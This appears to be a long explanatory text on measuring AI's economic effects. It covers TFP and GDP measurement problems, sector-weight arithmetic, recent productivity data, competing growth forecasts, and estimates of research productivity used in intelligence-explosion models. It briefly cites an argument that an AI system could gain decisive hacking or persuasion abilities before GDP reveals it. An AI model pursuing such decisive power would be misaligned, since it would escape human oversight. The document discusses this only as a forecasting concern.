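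A price index that tracks lamps, candles and fuel can miss most of the fall in the price of light. If a new lamp costs the same to buy and run as an old one but shines ten times as brightly, an index of lamp prices doesn't change, even though the price per lumen, the unit of light output, has fallen by 90 percent.

Free goods are even harder to measure, because they have no price to adjust. Encyclopaedia Britannica stopped printing in 2012. Its sales had counted towards GDP, whereas Wikipedia, with more than 60 times as many articles, adds almost nothing beyond the cost of its servers. Measured output fell even though people gained a larger encyclopaedia. Free chatbots raise the same problem.

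The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it includes huge spending on equipment, while understating AI's wider productivity gains.

These errors affect estimates of the growth rate more than estimates of acceleration. If errors in price indices had hidden one percentage point of growth every year since 1950, true growth would have been higher than measured growth but would have sped up and slowed down at the same times. The error would have to grow to hide an explosion, which might happen if AI delivers most of its benefits through free services or new products.

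### Sector weights

Even with perfect price indices, a dramatic technological advance in one industry may barely raise aggregate TFP. Aggregate TFP weights each industry by how much people spend on its products, and people often spend a smaller share of their income on things that become very cheap. Electricity generation makes up only about 2 percent of UK GDP today, as Coyle notes, and printing about 0.5 percent.

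The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which people increase their purchases of one good relative to others when its relative price falls by 1 percent. If σ is below 1, relative purchases rise by a smaller percentage than the relative price falls, so the good's share of spending shrinks.

Let w be the sector's initial share of spending, and let its productivity rise by a factor of x. If productivity in the rest of the economy is constant and prices follow costs, aggregate productivity rises by a factor of

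G = [w · x^(σ−1) + (1 − w)]^(1/(σ−1))

Suppose a sector with 5 percent of spending becomes ten times as productive, and σ is 0.5.

1. The price of the sector's product falls to a tenth.
2. People buy about 3.2 times as much of it relative to everything else, since 10^0.5 is 3.16.
3. The sector's share of spending falls from 5 percent to 1.6 percent.
4. The bracket in the formula is 0.05 × 0.316 + 0.95, or 0.966. Raising it to the power −2 gives 1.072.

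Aggregate TFP rises by about 7 percent. If the sector became infinitely productive and its product cost nothing, the first term would vanish and G would be 0.95^(−2), so TFP would be only about 11 percent higher than at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | TFP gain if the sector is ten times as productive | TFP gain if it is infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 4.7% | 5.3% |
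| 0.5 | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| 1 (constant spending shares) | 12.2% | No limit |
| 2 | 45% | No limit |

With σ at 0.5, a second tenfold improvement would add 2.3 percent to TFP and a third would add 0.7 percent. If each improvement took ten years, productivity in the sector would grow by a steady 26 percent a year. But the sector's contribution to annual TFP growth would fall from 0.7 percentage points in the first decade to 0.2 in the second and less than 0.1 in the third, which would look like a slowdown in the aggregate data.

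By the same arithmetic, if the sector's productivity became infinite at a finite date, aggregate TFP would approach a level 11 percent above where it began. TFP would behave like the percentage score in Ord's example, which reaches its maximum when the time between failures becomes infinite. No fixed factor converts growth in the sector's productivity into TFP growth. A 1 percent improvement in the sector raises TFP by 0.05 percent at first, but by only 0.016 percent after the sector's productivity has risen tenfold and 0.005 percent after a second tenfold rise.

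How far TFP can rise depends mainly on how much of the economy improves. With σ at 0.5, infinite productivity in sectors that make up 30 percent of spending would roughly double TFP. At 50 percent of spending, TFP would quadruple, and at 90 percent it would rise a hundredfold. An explosion confined to AI software could be nearly invisible in TFP, but one that spread to most of what people buy would be obvious. Jones makes the same point with computers, noting that each of us has access to 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive.

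Output can also grow explosively with almost no TFP growth. Suppose machines did all the work and capital's cost share rose to nearly 1. If the stock of machines and total output both grew by 30 percent a year, growth accounting would attribute nearly all 30 points to capital and almost none to TFP. This matters because automated production is one of the main routes to explosive growth in economic models.

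### The dispute over TFP and innovation

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) argues that economists should never use TFP to measure innovation. It responds to Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who divided US TFP growth by the number of researchers and found a steep decline in research productivity.

Their main evidence that TFP does not measure innovation is a list of periods in which TFP fell while technology improved. US TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy, TFP was 5 percent lower in 2019 than in 1970, although real GDP per person had doubled. TFP in the United Kingdom was lower in 2019 than in 2003.

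TFP may be defensible in some of these cases. Oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, and an economy built around cheap oil could produce less from the same workers and machines when oil became scarce. On this view, TFP measures how productively an economy can use its technology under current conditions, so it can fall even if nobody has lost any knowledge.

That defence does not help a forecaster who uses TFP as A in the idea production function. In that equation, dA/dt is positive whenever anyone does research, so A cannot fall. Every decline in measured TFP must come from something the equation leaves out. Over a few years, these influences can be larger than the effect of research.

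Guzey and colleagues also object that researchers do not aim to raise TFP, and that many talented people work for companies whose main products are free. They dispute Bloom and his co-authors' treatment of US TFP growth as exponential, finding that TFP has risen by roughly the same amount each year since 1950.

Measuring progress in percentages rather than absolute amounts can reverse a conclusion about research productivity. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially and the number of semiconductor researchers rose 18-fold. Each researcher became 18 times less productive if an idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, but about 64,000 times more productive if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors.

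Bloom and his co-authors replied in an appendix to the essay. They agree that ideas have no natural unit and explain that they study exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. They claim that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, since growth rates have been stable or falling while research effort has risen substantially. Linear growth would strengthen this conclusion, because if research effort has to grow exponentially just to keep productivity rising linearly, exponential productivity growth requires even more effort.

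The reply is convincing on the question it addresses, since it depends only on growth rates and research effort, not on what counts as an idea. But it doesn't defend TFP as a measure of innovation or answer the examples from Italy and the 1970s. A forecaster can therefore use TFP to ask how much research has accompanied a given rate of economic growth. Inferring how fast technology itself improves requires a separate argument that the other influences on TFP cancel out.

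### GDP as a measure of takeoff

A similar dispute concerns GDP, which economists use to calculate TFP. Some forecasters have defined the speed of an AI takeoff by how fast world output grows. Paul Christiano, for example, described a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, argued in a 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, that the point of no return could come before GDP growth speeds up noticeably. After that point, people can no longer do much to change how AI affects the future. For instance, an AI system might gain decisive abilities in research, hacking or persuasion while its developer still used it mostly in-house. Most of the economy would carry on as before, and anyone waiting for GDP growth to accelerate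 would get the warning too late.

The objection applies even if the statistics are perfect, because it concerns timing and power rather than living standards. But it is only a reason not to infer slow AI progress from slow GDP growth. A sustained jump in growth to 20 or 30 percent a year would still be strong evidence that something extraordinary had happened.

GDP is easier to defend as a measure of what people gain. The Cato Institute's *GDP Good Actually* defends real GDP per person as a proxy for living standards because people value most of the things it includes, such as food, housing and health care. Statisticians also calculate it in a standard way, so it can be compared across countries and decades. Coyle goes further, arguing that economic value comes from meeting people's needs, regardless of what the technology can do.

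On this view, GDP growth correctly measures the small gain in the worked case. If people mainly want things that the improved sector does not provide, making its product free leaves them only about 11 percent better off, even though a measure of technology would show an infinite improvement.

However, a product's small share of spending is a poor guide to how much people would lose without it. Electricity, for example, can be indispensable even if it accounts for only 2 percent of GDP. If the sector in the earlier example became ten times less productive instead of ten times more, aggregate productivity would fall by 19 percent. If it became a hundred times less productive, the loss would be 52 percent.

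### AI in the productivity data

By late 2026, AI had changed investment far more visibly than productivity. US TFP grew 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure, the most recent, is slightly below the average since 1987. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent a year.

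Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. Productivity has grown faster in recent years, but most of the pickup began before generative AI spread. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which would explain a small aggregate effect even if AI is very productive where firms do use it. According to a separate Federal Reserve note (2026), financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI, but output and employment data show few signs of a broad transformation.

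Sytsma uses growth accounting and Fernald's adjusted series to compare 2010–2019 with 2023 to mid-2025. The contribution of extra capital per hour to labor productivity growth rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and the contribution of worker quality rose from 0.2 to 0.4 points. TFP growth improved only modestly. This fits the early part of a J-curve, but it also fits an investment boom that never raises TFP much. Sytsma cautions that the comparison does not identify AI as the cause.

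The AI boom has also raised demand, which can be mistaken for a gain in productive capacity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data-centre construction and the accompanying rise in share prices have together raised US GDP by about 0.6 percent, excluding any productivity benefit. He thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs debatable and not large.

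The strongest signs that AI is raising productivity come from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The sector has long grown faster than the economy, averaging 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so the latest increase is about 6 percentage points above its average.

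The sector employs 1.8 percent of US workers. If it produces 5 percent of output, near the top of the range that Guzey and colleagues cite, those 6 points of extra growth would add only about 0.3 points to growth in the whole economy. The figures also measure output per worker, not TFP. A company that fills a new data centre with expensive chips can greatly raise its output per worker through additional capital alone.

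Surveys of firms are somewhat more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, find that US executives report productivity gains from AI and expect larger ones, but that measured gains are smaller than perceived ones. The executives attribute the gains mostly to innovation and higher demand, and less to lower costs. Price indices tend to miss new or better products, so part of the gap could be a measurement problem. Executives may also overestimate their gains from AI.

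### One formula with different inputs

Forecasts of AI's effect on TFP vary widely even when economists use the same method. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu published one forecast and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published another, both calculated by multiplying the same four quantities. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
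|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's result is about ten times as large, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three. The largest gap is in the share of tasks that AI could affect. That share can change as AI systems improve, so an estimate based on 2024 systems may soon be too low.

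The formula also has a ceiling. If AI could affect every task, firms could profitably automate all of them and the cost saving were 100 percent, TFP would rise by labour's full share. With Aghion and Bunel's figure, that is 57 percent, or about 4.6 percent a year over ten years. The formula is an approximation for modest changes, and it includes no feedback from better technology to faster research. Because the method would not produce an explosion with any inputs, neither forecast is evidence against one.

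Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a related approach for the years to 2030. Their modest scenario raises TFP by 0.7 percent over six years and their extreme scenario by 13.4 percent. Annual GDP growth reaches about 15 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario, while AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in the modest one.

### Forecasts of double-digit growth

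Cunningham (2025) collected forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, including 0.07 percentage points from Acemoglu and 18 points from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Double-digit forecasts are common among people who work in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent or more.

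In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They hold this view even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and expect it to continue.

Moll and Imas translate growth rates into levels of income. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent a year, it grows tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. They think most people would forecast slower growth if they considered these levels first. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it cannot settle the dispute, because our sense of what is plausible comes from a long period of growth at about 2 percent, and the dispute is about whether that period will end.

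Their stronger argument concerns the conditions for explosive growth. They accept that a standard textbook model produces it once capital can replace labour, because labour then no longer holds back production. But they list five assumptions that must all hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
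4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

The second assumption is the sector-weight problem in another form. If people respond to cheap software and advice by spending more on housing, personal care and other things AI has not made cheaper, those things come to make up most of GDP and slow its growth.

Other forecasters reply that AI could affect far more than 5 percent of the economy. Potlogea and Ho found that growth in Epoch AI's *GATE* model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent required automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The sector-weight formula shows how partial automation could temporarily produce such fast growth. If 30 percent of spending went to things that AI made almost free, output would double at an elasticity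 of 0.5. If the doubling took four years, growth would average about 19 percent a year. Growth would continue at that pace only if automation kept spreading to new tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add that AI would let the workforce grow rapidly, since firms could build more AI workers much faster than the human population grows. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, draws a parallel with the past 10,000 years, over which growth in world output accelerated greatly. For most of that time, more output supported more people, who produced more output and ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out a tenfold acceleration, but they also warn against high confidence that it will happen.

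Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked experts for forecasts and analysed why they differed. Beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the variation than beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. Better measures of AI progress would therefore leave much of this disagreement unresolved. Evidence on how easily people and firms substitute cheap automated goods for everything else would address it more directly.

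Moll has bet money on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he agrees to pay the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent in a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, MacAskill will pay him $10,000. MacAskill breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession cannot decide the bet, and the population count includes only human beings. Both sides accept the official GDP series with its existing price index, so MacAskill could lose even if AI software had improved a millionfold by 2033, as long as people still spent most of their money on other things.

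## Research productivity

Total factor productivity tracks how much more an economy produces from the same inputs, but not how much research the improvement took. Research productivity accounts for that research by dividing the growth rate of a technology measure by the effective number of researchers working on it. If a technology improves by 5 percent a year with 1,000 researchers and later improves at the same rate with 2,000, research productivity has halved. Forecasters need to know how fast it falls because this decline is their main evidence on the difficulty parameter β.

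The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who conclude that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere they looked. The blog Nintil notes that they calculate how much research it takes to keep progress going, rather than joining the usual debate over whether progress has stagnated. An earlier working paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses the same method but has slightly different figures for the whole economy.

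### Counting researchers by what they cost

Few statistics show how many people work on improving a particular technology, but many show how much firms and governments spend on that work. Bloom and colleagues divide this spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. They call the result, which is the number of such people the money could have hired, the effective number of researchers. Suppose a company spends $10 million on research when the average graduate earns $50,000, and $40 million when the average graduate earns $100,000. Its spending has quadrupled, but its effective number of researchers has doubled, from 200 to 400.

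Dividing research spending by a consumer price index would make research productivity seem to fall even if a team of constant size kept delivering the same percentage improvement every year. Wages rise along with productivity, so the team would cost more each year even after inflation, and its research effort would seem to grow.

Using wages also helps account for differences in talent, because if laboratories hire the best people first and pay later recruits less, the later recruits add less to the measure. But the method relies on graduate pay tracking the price of research. Bloom and colleagues point out that the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. Graduate pay would then have risen more slowly than the price of a given level of talent, and the measure would overstate the growth in research effort. When they used GDP per person instead of graduate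 pay, they got similar results.

### From computer chips to the whole economy

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They measured research effort by adding up the spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world. Research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 percent a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate of transistor counts would have risen 18-fold too.

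The size of the fall in research productivity depends on which research counts. Semiconductors accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010, so much of its later research may have had nothing to do with transistor density. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the fall shrank to 8-fold. With a broader definition it was 26-fold, and for Intel alone it was 347-fold. The Intel figure is so large because the company was tiny in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research.

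For crops, the output is yield per acre and the input is spending on research to raise it. Between 1969 and 2009, research productivity for corn fell by 9.9 percent a year on a narrow definition of that research and by 6.2 percent on a broader one. It also fell for soybeans and wheat on both definitions. For cotton, it fell on the narrow definition but rose by 1.3 percent a year on the broader one, the only increase in the paper's summary of results.

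In medicine, Bloom and colleagues studied new drugs and falling death rates from cancer and heart disease. For the diseases, they measured research input by counting publications or clinical trials. For all cancers together, research productivity fell by 0.6 percent a year when the input was publications, but by 5.7 percent a year when it was trials. In two of the cancer series, research productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so a single β may not describe a field over its whole history.

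These cases might be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded US firms, measuring output as growth in sales, employment, stock-market value or sales per worker. Among 469 firms with data for three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at about 12 percent of the firms. The sample left out decades in which a firm shrank, which could have biased the result. When Bloom and colleagues kept those decades and counted all growth below 1 percent as 1 percent, research productivity still fell 7.9-fold. Sales can also grow for many reasons besides new ideas.

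The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* reports that research productivity fell by 5.2 percent a year for German firms and faster for Chinese firms. In China the effective number of researchers grew by 21.9 percent a year from 2001 to 2019, or about 35-fold over the period. Constant research productivity would have required an unlikely 35-fold rise in the firms' growth rates.

For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure research output as TFP growth, averaged over each decade. They add back the contribution of research that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts as capital, which avoids one of the gaps in the official series. They measure research input as investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Since the 1930s this input has risen 23-fold, while research productivity has fallen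 41-fold. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 of that fall, and the rise in input accounts for the rest. At this pace research productivity halves every 13 years.

The studies of single products and of the whole economy complement each other. Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy, so new fields have not made up for diminishing returns on existing products. In the chip and crop studies, the number of researchers per product also rose, which suggests that total research did not grow only because a larger economy makes more products.

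### Reading β from the decline

When the duplication parameter λ is 1, research productivity in the idea production function is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the technology level. Research productivity therefore falls by about β percent for each 1 percent rise in A, so β equals the rate at which productivity declines divided by the growth rate of A. This gives 7/35, or 0.2, for Moore's Law and about 5/1.5, or a little over 3, for the whole economy. The table lists the 2017 estimates, along with the returns to research effort, r, which is 1/β when λ is 1.

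| Domain | Period | Annual change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Moore's Law | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn (narrow, broad) | 1969–2009 | −9.9%, −6.2% | 7.2, 4.5 | 0.14, 0.22 |
| Soybeans (narrow, broad) | 1969–2009 | −7.3%, −4.4% | 6.3, 3.8 | 0.16, 0.26 |
| Wheat (narrow, broad) | 1969–2009 | −6.1%, −3.3% | 6.8, 3.7 | 0.15, 0.27 |
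| Cotton (narrow, broad) | 1969–2009 | −3.4%, +1.3% | 2.5, −0.9 | 0.40, not meaningful |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | none | none |
| Firms, by sales | 3 decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Firms, by employment | 3 decades | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.56 |

The published version gives a β of 3.1 for the whole economy. Other forecasters derive their r of 0.32 from this estimate. The medical series have no β because their outputs are not exponential growth rates.

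Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet the β for chips is far lower. Bloom and colleagues explain that demand for better chips drew in researchers so quickly that the industry achieved many doublings, each only slightly harder than the last. A rapid decline in research productivity therefore doesn't by itself mean that a technology has poor prospects for explosive growth.

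The gap between the β of 0.2 for transistor counts and 3.4 for the whole economy also reflects the units of measurement. Raising a measure to a power changes its β, and nobody knows what power of the transistor count corresponds to TFP. If doubling the number of transistors made a chip only 4 percent more useful, the β for chips measured by usefulness would be 3.4, the same as for the whole economy.

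### Percentages or fixed amounts

All these results measure progress against a constant percentage improvement per researcher. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong accepted that ideas are getting harder to find by this standard but asked, "why should that be the benchmark?" He added that an innovation naturally makes less difference to people who are already much richer.

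The alternative is to count the absolute amount each researcher adds. The choice of standard matters for US data since the 1930s, because TFP grew by about 1.5 percent a year and roughly tripled.

| | 1930s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Annual percentage growth of TFP | 1 | 0.56 |
| Level of TFP | 1 | 3 |
| Annual gain in TFP, as a fixed amount | 1 | 1.7 |
| Research effort | 1 | 23 |
| Percentage growth per researcher | 1 | 1/41 |
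| Fixed amount per researcher | 1 | 1/14 |

Research productivity falls 41-fold when progress is measured in proportional terms and 14-fold when it is measured in absolute terms. For transistors, Guzey and colleagues showed that it falls on the proportional measure but rises on the absolute one. The direction on the absolute measure depends on β. When λ is 1, the absolute gain per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), so as A grows, the gain falls if β is above 1 and rises if β is below 1.

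Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* that TFP growth in the United States and many other countries is better described as a constant yearly amount than as a constant percentage. If he is right, the yearly gain has stayed the same since the 1930s while research effort has risen 23-fold, so the gain per researcher has fallen by a factor of 23 even when measured in absolute terms.

Bloom and colleagues defined an idea as a fixed percentage improvement because they wanted to test the assumption that a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. This assumption comes from the growth models that Paul Romer, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt developed around 1990, in which a permanent research subsidy raises the growth rate permanently.

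In the models that fit their results better, growth continues only as long as research effort keeps growing. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calls this the semi-endogenous view. To keep US growth steady, research effort has to double every 13 years. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reviewed the intense debate for the OECD and found considerable consensus about what the data show, with most of the disagreement being about what to call it.

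A forecaster can use either benchmark, because both describe the same equation with the same β. Philippon's finding is a more serious problem. If TFP rises by the same amount each year regardless of the number of researchers, β may be just high enough to offset the extra effort, or λ may be zero. If λ is zero, research effort has no effect on TFP, and adding millions of AI researchers wouldn't raise it.

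### Estimating λ and β separately

Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1. They argued that their wage adjustment already accounts for declining talent, that duplication should matter less when research grows gradually, and that economists don't agree on a value for λ. A lower λ would not change their conclusion that research productivity has fallen. But in an AI explosion, research effort could increase a thousandfold within a few years, and the outcome would then depend heavily on λ.

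Erdil and colleagues surveyed four ways to estimate the parameters. All of them require a measure of research effort that matches the measure of technology, which often doesn't exist. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include Nordhaus's price of light, but they could not assemble a series covering all the research that had lowered it, including work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The measure of technology can be just as uncertain. Two estimates of China's TFP growth from 1978 to 2004, 3.6 percent a year and about zero, differ because they use different figures for China's output in 1978.

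The simplest method divides the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research effort. It needs only two numbers, but it gives only r, not λ and β separately, and it works best when both series have been growing exponentially for a long time. In a young field, it can greatly overestimate r. Suppose the true λ and β are both 1, so that r is 1. Research effort grows by 5 percent a year, while the technology starts from a low level and at first improves by 20 percent a year. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of about 2.6 for the first decade, 1.6 for the second and 1.3 for the third. A forecaster with data from only the first decade would wrongly predict an explosion.

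The US economy has a milder form of the same problem. Research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year and TFP by about 1.5 percent, so the simple ratio gives an r of 0.35. Bloom and colleagues get 0.29 with their method because TFP growth also slowed, which they attribute to ideas becoming harder to find.

Linear regression can in principle separate λ from β. Taking logarithms of the idea production function gives

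log(growth rate of A) = log δ + λ · log R − β · log A

A researcher can fit this equation to yearly data only if A rises in every period, because the logarithm of a negative growth rate does not exist. TFP often fails to meet this condition. A more basic problem arises when R and A both grow steadily. Their logarithms are then both straight lines over time, so the regression cannot separate their effects. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year and TFP by 1.25 percent, the data fit any pair of values with β/λ = 3.2, such as λ = 1 with β = 3.2 or λ = 0.5 with β = 1.6.

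The equation has three unknowns, λ, β and δ, so estimating them requires the value of A on at least four dates, even with perfect data. Real data contain random variation, so more dates are needed. Erdil and colleagues therefore propose a third method, which adds chance to the equation and finds the parameters that make the observed series most likely. Their model allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in the chess program Stockfish when its developers introduced neural networks in 2020. But the estimates differ substantially between a model in which each unit of research succeeds or fails independently and one in which all research done at the same time shares the same luck.

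When data are scarce, Erdil and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of this approach. The researcher starts with a range of plausible values for λ and β and narrows it using the data. This shows how uncertain the estimates are, but with only a few observations they mostly reflect the starting range.

Erdil and colleagues propose a minimum standard for any measure of research effort: it should explain the technology series better than an equation in which λ is zero. They report that measures of research effort often fail to do so. These failures mean that a smooth upward trend fits the data about as well whether or not research caused it, not that research is useless. Most of the confidence that λ is positive comes from evidence outside these series.

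Published estimates vary accordingly. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies in which λ ranges from 0.10 to 0.85. In the same studies, β ranges from −0.44 to about 1, far below Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy. Several of them use patents as the output, so their β applies to a different unit of output, and patents per researcher show a different pattern.

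### Three hundred years of progress in ten

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, shows how a forecast uses these parameters. The forecast starts when AI systems contribute as much research effort as all human researchers. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold a year for ten years. The 50-fold rise in TFP and the 300 years of progress mentioned earlier come from this scenario.

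MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues, who lowered their β from 3.1 to 2.4 when they allowed for duplication. The following steps reproduce the calculation, treating all ordinary growth rates as continuous.

1. Without AI, research effort grows by 4 percent a year, so TFP grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent.
2. AI research effort multiplies by 5 each year, which comes to roughly ten million over the decade.
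3. Raising this to the power 0.75 allows for duplication. Effective research at the end of the decade is about 175,000 times today's, and the total over the decade equals about 145,000 years of research at today's rate.
4. A^β rises in proportion to total research. One year at today's rate adds 2.4 × 1.25, or 3 percent of its starting value, so 145,000 years raise it about 4,340-fold.
5. TFP itself rises by a factor of 4,340^(1/2.4), or 33.
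6. At 1.25 percent a year, a 33-fold rise takes about 280 years.

This exact solution gives somewhat lower values than the published figures of 50-fold and more than 300 years, which MacAskill and Moorhouse obtained numerically. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the inputs.

The result in years does not depend on β, provided that progress without AI follows the same equation. Human researchers would reach the same TFP once they had done the same total amount of research, and β does not affect how long that takes. β does have a large effect on the TFP figure. Halving β to 1.2 changes the 33-fold rise to about 1,100-fold, and doubling it to 4.8 changes it to less than sixfold, but the equivalent stays at 280 years. These figures let ordinary growth change with β, to 2.5 percent a year for the lower value and 0.6 percent for the higher one. A forecaster who fixed ordinary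 growth at 1.25 percent would get about 510 years for the lower β and 150 for the higher one.

The value of λ matters more. Each pair in the next table has the same ratio, so a long period of steady growth could not show which pair is correct.

| λ | β | Rise in TFP over the decade | Equivalent in ordinary years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 48-fold | 310 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 33-fold | 280 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15-fold | 220 |
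| 0.25 | 0.8 | 3-fold | 86 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect a λ closer to 1 for AI. They cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers to a decline in average ability as the profession expands. But additional copies of an AI system would be as able as the first. Even with a λ of 0.5, MacAskill and Moorhouse would still estimate more than two centuries of progress, so their conclusion fails only if duplication is very severe.

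The conversion into years also depends on how fast human research effort would otherwise have grown. At 4 percent a year, it would grow about 70,000-fold over those 280 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that population growth, now about 1 percent and falling, eventually limits the number of researchers. If human research effort grew by only 1 percent a year, matching the AI decade would take over 900 years, though TFP would still rise 33-fold. Years of "ordinary progress" are a poor unit over such long periods because nobody expects current conditions to last that long.

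The scenario assumes that AI research effort grows because better algorithms multiply the work done per unit of computation by 2.5 each year and the computation available for running AI systems doubles each year. Both trends are slower than those MacAskill and Moorhouse report for recent years, and the scenario includes no growth in training computation and no feedback from AI research into AI software. However, it assumes that every gain in efficiency becomes extra research effort, so the conversion elasticity η is 1.

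The forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade leaves a wide margin for error here. With λ = 3/4, it requires research effort to grow about 2.2-fold a year, slightly more than the doubling that MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate. If algorithms stopped improving and only the number of computers doubled each year, a decade would still produce about 80 years of progress.

The calculation covers only thinking, but much research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that, averaged across fields, rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for little progress in medicine or particle physics. That is a fair defence of a forecast about scientific ideas in general. But Bloom and colleagues estimated β in units of TFP, which the slowest sectors can come to dominate, so the defence does not work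 for a forecast of TFP.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a different equation, which they credit to Phil Trammell. In this version, the growth rate of TFP rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same number of percentage points to growth:

growth rate of A = θ · ln(R)

They choose the constants so that TFP grows by 1.5 percent a year today and a 1 percent rise in effort raises the growth rate by 0.75 percent, as it does in the standard equation with λ = 3/4. They also assume that ideas do not get harder to find. After a ten-million-fold rise in effort, TFP grows by 19.6 percent a year, about 13 times as fast as today, but the growth rate takes seven and a half years to pass ten times today's. Over the decade, TFP rises about 2.9-fold, equivalent to 70 years of growth at 1.5 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case for a century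 of progress in a decade is less clear under this equation, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

The two equations give the same result for a small increase in research today and diverge only as the increase becomes very large. Bloom and colleagues' data cover a 23-fold rise in research effort over about 80 years. In the fivefold-a-year scenario, AI research effort grows by more than that before the end of its second year.

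## Patents and papers

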